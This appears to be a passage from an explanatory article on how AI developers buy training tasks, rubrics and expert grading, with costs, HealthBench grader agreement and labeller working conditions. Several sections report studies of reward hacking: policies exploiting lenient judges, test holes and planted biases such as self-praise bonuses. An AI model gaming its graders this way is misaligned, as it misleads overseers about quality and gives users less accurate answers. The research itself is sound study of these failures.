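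Tests with known holes do not always lead to cheating. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. But when language models reviewed 1,344 passing solutions from five of the highest-scoring models, they confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The review was strict and may have missed some wrong solutions, but it suggests that these models mostly solved the tasks as intended. Training directly on the same tests would push models much harder toward using the holes.

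It is less clear how much hardening improves the trained model. Zhang found almost no gain at small scale, but Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three sets of coding tasks and reported better results from training. For benchmarks, OpenAI now recommends that experienced programmers write new tasks instead of adapting old project records.

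## Experts who write tasks and grading criteria

OpenAI advises having experienced programmers write new benchmark tasks, and AI developers already pay experts to write tasks for training. Companies that used to supply people to rank answers now also hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers to write tasks and grading criteria.

### What developers buy

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI. The interviewees worked at start-ups that build environments, at newer AI labs and at the largest developers. They know the field from their work, but their figures are hard to check because they spoke anonymously and some of them sell environments.

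A supplier sells an environment together with tasks to do in it. The environment might be a copy of the holiday-rental site Airbnb, with realistic listings and working filters. One task could be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks the answer. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, a task could be to summarise revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one because setting up a code repository is fairly cheap.

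The first tasks were in mathematics and coding. Coding tasks are still in heavy demand, and demand is growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Developers mostly use the tasks for reinforcement learning. They also use successful attempts as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which is more practical when a good attempt is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

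Specialist start-ups and older labelling companies, such as Surge and Mercor, sell environments to AI developers. According to one founder, the labelling companies' main advantage is that they can staff a project quickly. Developers also build their own environments, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

### What a task costs

The price of a simple website copy comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The other figures come from people Barber and Denain do not name.

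| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | \$200 to \$2,000 |
| An exceptionally complex software task | About \$20,000, but rare |
| A simple copy of a website | About \$20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About \$300,000 |
| A contract | \$300,000 to \$500,000, or often seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over the following year. Even that would be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend about \$19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

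The cost of computing can also justify paying more for better tasks. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that training uses about \$2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize has an interest in making expensive tasks look worthwhile, but the reasoning is sound if the estimate is roughly right. Suppose half of one supplier's \$200 tasks are usable, and 90% of another's \$2,000 tasks. If the developer trains on all of them, each usable task costs \$5,200 from the first supplier and about \$4,900 from the second, including computing. Checking tasks before training would change this, because the developer could discard the bad ones for much less than \$2,400 each.

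Comparisons cost far less than tasks. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers judge legal work, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. At \$125 an hour, the rate the researchers assumed for most of the lawyers, a comparison costs \$4. For \$1,000, a developer could buy one mid-priced task or 250 comparisons. If labellers are right 84% of the time, as OpenAI's probably were, 250 comparisons provide at most about 91 bits of information. Getting as much information from the task would take 91 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, or about 470 attempts at a pass rate of 3%.

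The money spent on the task, including Mechanize's \$2,400 for computing, would buy 850 comparisons, which carry up to 311 bits. So the task is not clearly better value the first time a developer uses it. But the developer can use it again on the next model, while the comparisons describe answers from a model that will soon be out of date. A supplier can also sell the same task to several developers. The drawback is that a faulty grader scores attempts wrongly for as long as the task is in use, unlike a mistaken comparison, which affects only one label.

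### Difficulty and quality

Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, so that the model has some successes to learn from. This is much lower than the 20% that Lambert gives as a common lower limit, and it requires many attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128.

If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if another expert had solved it without seeing the solution. Some tasks that start with a 0% pass rate become useful later in training, so one interviewee suggested mixing them with tasks at 5% and 30%. Once a task's pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might replace it with a harder one.

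Interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes many rounds. Another said the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while growing, because experts are easier to find than to manage. A researcher complained that many suppliers use AI tools to hastily build copies of websites, and that these copies have too many bugs to be useful.

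### How a rubric becomes a reward

When no program can check an answer, a rubric divides the judgement into smaller decisions that a language model can make. One example question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq.

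The rubric has seven criteria. Each belongs to one of four categories with a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

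In an invented example with three answers, Answer A covers everything. Answer B calculates the total correctly, describes the acidosis as severe and needing care, and then recommends giving all 780 mEq. Answer C gives the safe dose and explains the danger in two sentences, with no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
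| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains what the base deficit (a blood result) indicates | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not overlook the danger of rapid correction | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
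| **Reward from a strict judge** | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| **Reward from a lenient judge** | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The two judges differ on only one criterion, which requires an answer to show the calculation and mention a safer dose. Answer B only shows the calculation, but the lenient judge accepts that as enough. In a GRPO group of the three answers, the strict judge's scores would give advantages of +1.39, −0.91 and −0.49. The lenient judge's scores would give +1.41, −0.67 and −0.75, so training would discourage the short, safe answer more than the dangerous one.

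Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge could then mark Answer B down severely for its dose. This version worked best overall, but a single mark doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Doctors and model graders on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to test how well models answer health questions. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the unexpected concerns and changes of subject that real patients bring.

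A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' using macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria so that a grader can't do well by passing everything. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians.

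Matching physicians is a modest standard, because they often disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases.

Little of this disagreement arose because some physicians graded more harshly than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written cases should reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

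In two later comparisons, model graders did slightly worse than physicians. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* reports a macro F1 of 0.601 for a DeepSeek-R1 grader on 411 cancer-care criteria, compared with 0.625 among physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports between 0.667 and 0.674 for model graders and 0.728 for physicians on a small set of English HealthBench cases.

### Gains from rubric rewards

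Gunjal and colleagues at the data supplier Scale AI used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B in medicine and science. For most of the work, language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. In relative terms, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall mark, and 7% higher on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The improvement was small when the judge was given a reference answer.

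A separate experiment compared different sources of rubrics. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
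| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the largest gain over having it give an overall mark alone. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat using a reference answer, but the scores were 32.0% and 31.7%, a negligible difference. Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones when the model had a good answer to work from, so expert knowledge may matter more than who turns it into criteria.

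*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about grading. Judges given only the official answer scored just as consistently as judges given the full rubric (0.888 compared with 0.880, where 1 is perfect), but their scores were higher by about 7% of full marks.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result. Rubrics may be most useful alongside other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which checked answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

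### Policies that exploit the judge or the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, a second Scale AI team, tested how far a policy would exploit its judge. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then reviewed the judges' decisions using the same rubrics.

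At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and measured what share, weighted by importance, all three reviewers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

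Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. They also gave credit for points an answer only implied, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

The policy trained with the weak judge stopped improving, but the training reward did not show this. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise while training is working. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three reviewers' scores.

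The rubrics remained flawed even with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three reviewers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

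In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and only 8.6% to criteria that rewarded being correct or leaving something out. For HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. Rubrics probably favor inclusion because listing what an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. This weighting led the policy to write longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones.

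The reviewers in this study were models, and each set-up had only one training run. Model judges usually favour long answers, but the trained model's answers were the longer ones, so this bias cannot explain why the reviewers preferred the original answers.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the reward so that they knew what the policy could exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of its own answer. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. With a bonus for self-praise, the HealthBench score fell from 42.8% before training to 36.1%, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4%. The policy discovered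 a bias sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature. In the other two runs, it never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance. A bonus this large is artificial, so the experiment does not show how common such failures are.

### What experts notice without a rubric

Some qualities of expert work are hard to put into criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task. On some tasks, the lawyers scored the answers against rubrics written by legal experts, and on others they compared the answers in pairs.

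When graders compared answers, they chose the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Comparing took 1.92 minutes, while scoring with a rubric took 4.73. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, answers of different quality received the same number of points.

The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers collected 300 extra comparisons in which the better answer was shorter. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Removing that share would leave a rate of about 56%, close to the result for rubrics, although the same adjustment might also lower the rubric scores. Thorough legal answers may also need to be longer. The study tested evaluation, not training, and other rubrics might have done better.

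Human-written rubrics can focus on trivial details. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes one whose verdict depended on whether a response named a particular breakfast item, while more general criteria captured the preferred response's more coherent story. Experts can also apply the same criterion differently. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts who shared one rubric for business ideas still set their own thresholds.

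### AI feedback in place of human labels

Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a model rather than a person judges which answer is less harmful, using a fixed list of written principles. Newer rubrics apply the same idea with separate criteria for each prompt. Developers also use models as general-purpose raters, as DeepSeek did for R1's helpfulness labels.

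Model judges match people best on ordinary chat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's, so a model judge can be more consistent than people without being more valid.

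Some of the judges' biases resemble people's, such as preferring longer answers and being influenced by the order in which answers appear, but others are new. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour their own writing and that of related models, even when they grade with a rubric. This preference is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own text for its higher quality.

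Several models can also share an opinion that experts do not. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* reports that older models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time but with physicians only 57.9% of the time, and that physicians agreed with each other only 55.9% of the time. A vote among such models would look decisive on questions on which doctors disagree. Choosing judges from different companies may help, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a case where a panel of small, unrelated models matched human ratings more closely than one large model did.

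### The people who do the work

Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford University, trains models for Mercor. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from February 2026, describes how Chiao writes questions based on her own cases, some in patients' words and some in medical jargon. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric, and use it to grade the model's answers. This method does not suit every subject. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes, but its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that people disagree too much about what is funny.

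Experts can earn hundreds of dollars an hour, but many probably don't work full days. Mercor claims to pay 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day, or roughly \$133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Some workers describe much worse conditions. A communications expert, speaking under the pseudonym Victoria, told the Turkish news site bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, so she spent unpaid hours waiting for tasks. She had been billing 20 hours a week but billed only three in her last two weeks. Guidelines kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Another worker, at the Russian company Yandex, praised his team leaders but lost his job without notice when a two-year project ended. These two anonymous accounts do not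 show how common such treatment is.

Bianet also reports several legal disputes. Workers sued Mercor in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. The same month, Scale AI agreed to pay \$12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring, misclassification of contractors and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge faces claims of wage theft and misclassification.

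Nobody appears to have measured how these conditions affect the quality of tasks and rubrics. Withholding pay for slow work probably encourages people to rush. OpenAI tried to avoid this in its 2020 summary project by paying labellers by the hour. Tight time limits should hurt rubric grading most, since the lawyers took more than twice as long to grade with rubrics as to compare answers. When the guidelines keep changing, grades from different weeks may not follow the same standard.

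Contractors may also let a chatbot do the work, a worry one researcher raised with Barber and Denain. The results of Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this does little harm if an expert supplies a sound answer and the model only turns it into criteria. If the model supplies the answer too, the developer pays for expertise it doesn't get, and the grader may repeat the model's mistakes. Having a second expert solve each task independently would catch many of these errors, but the developer would have to pay that expert too.
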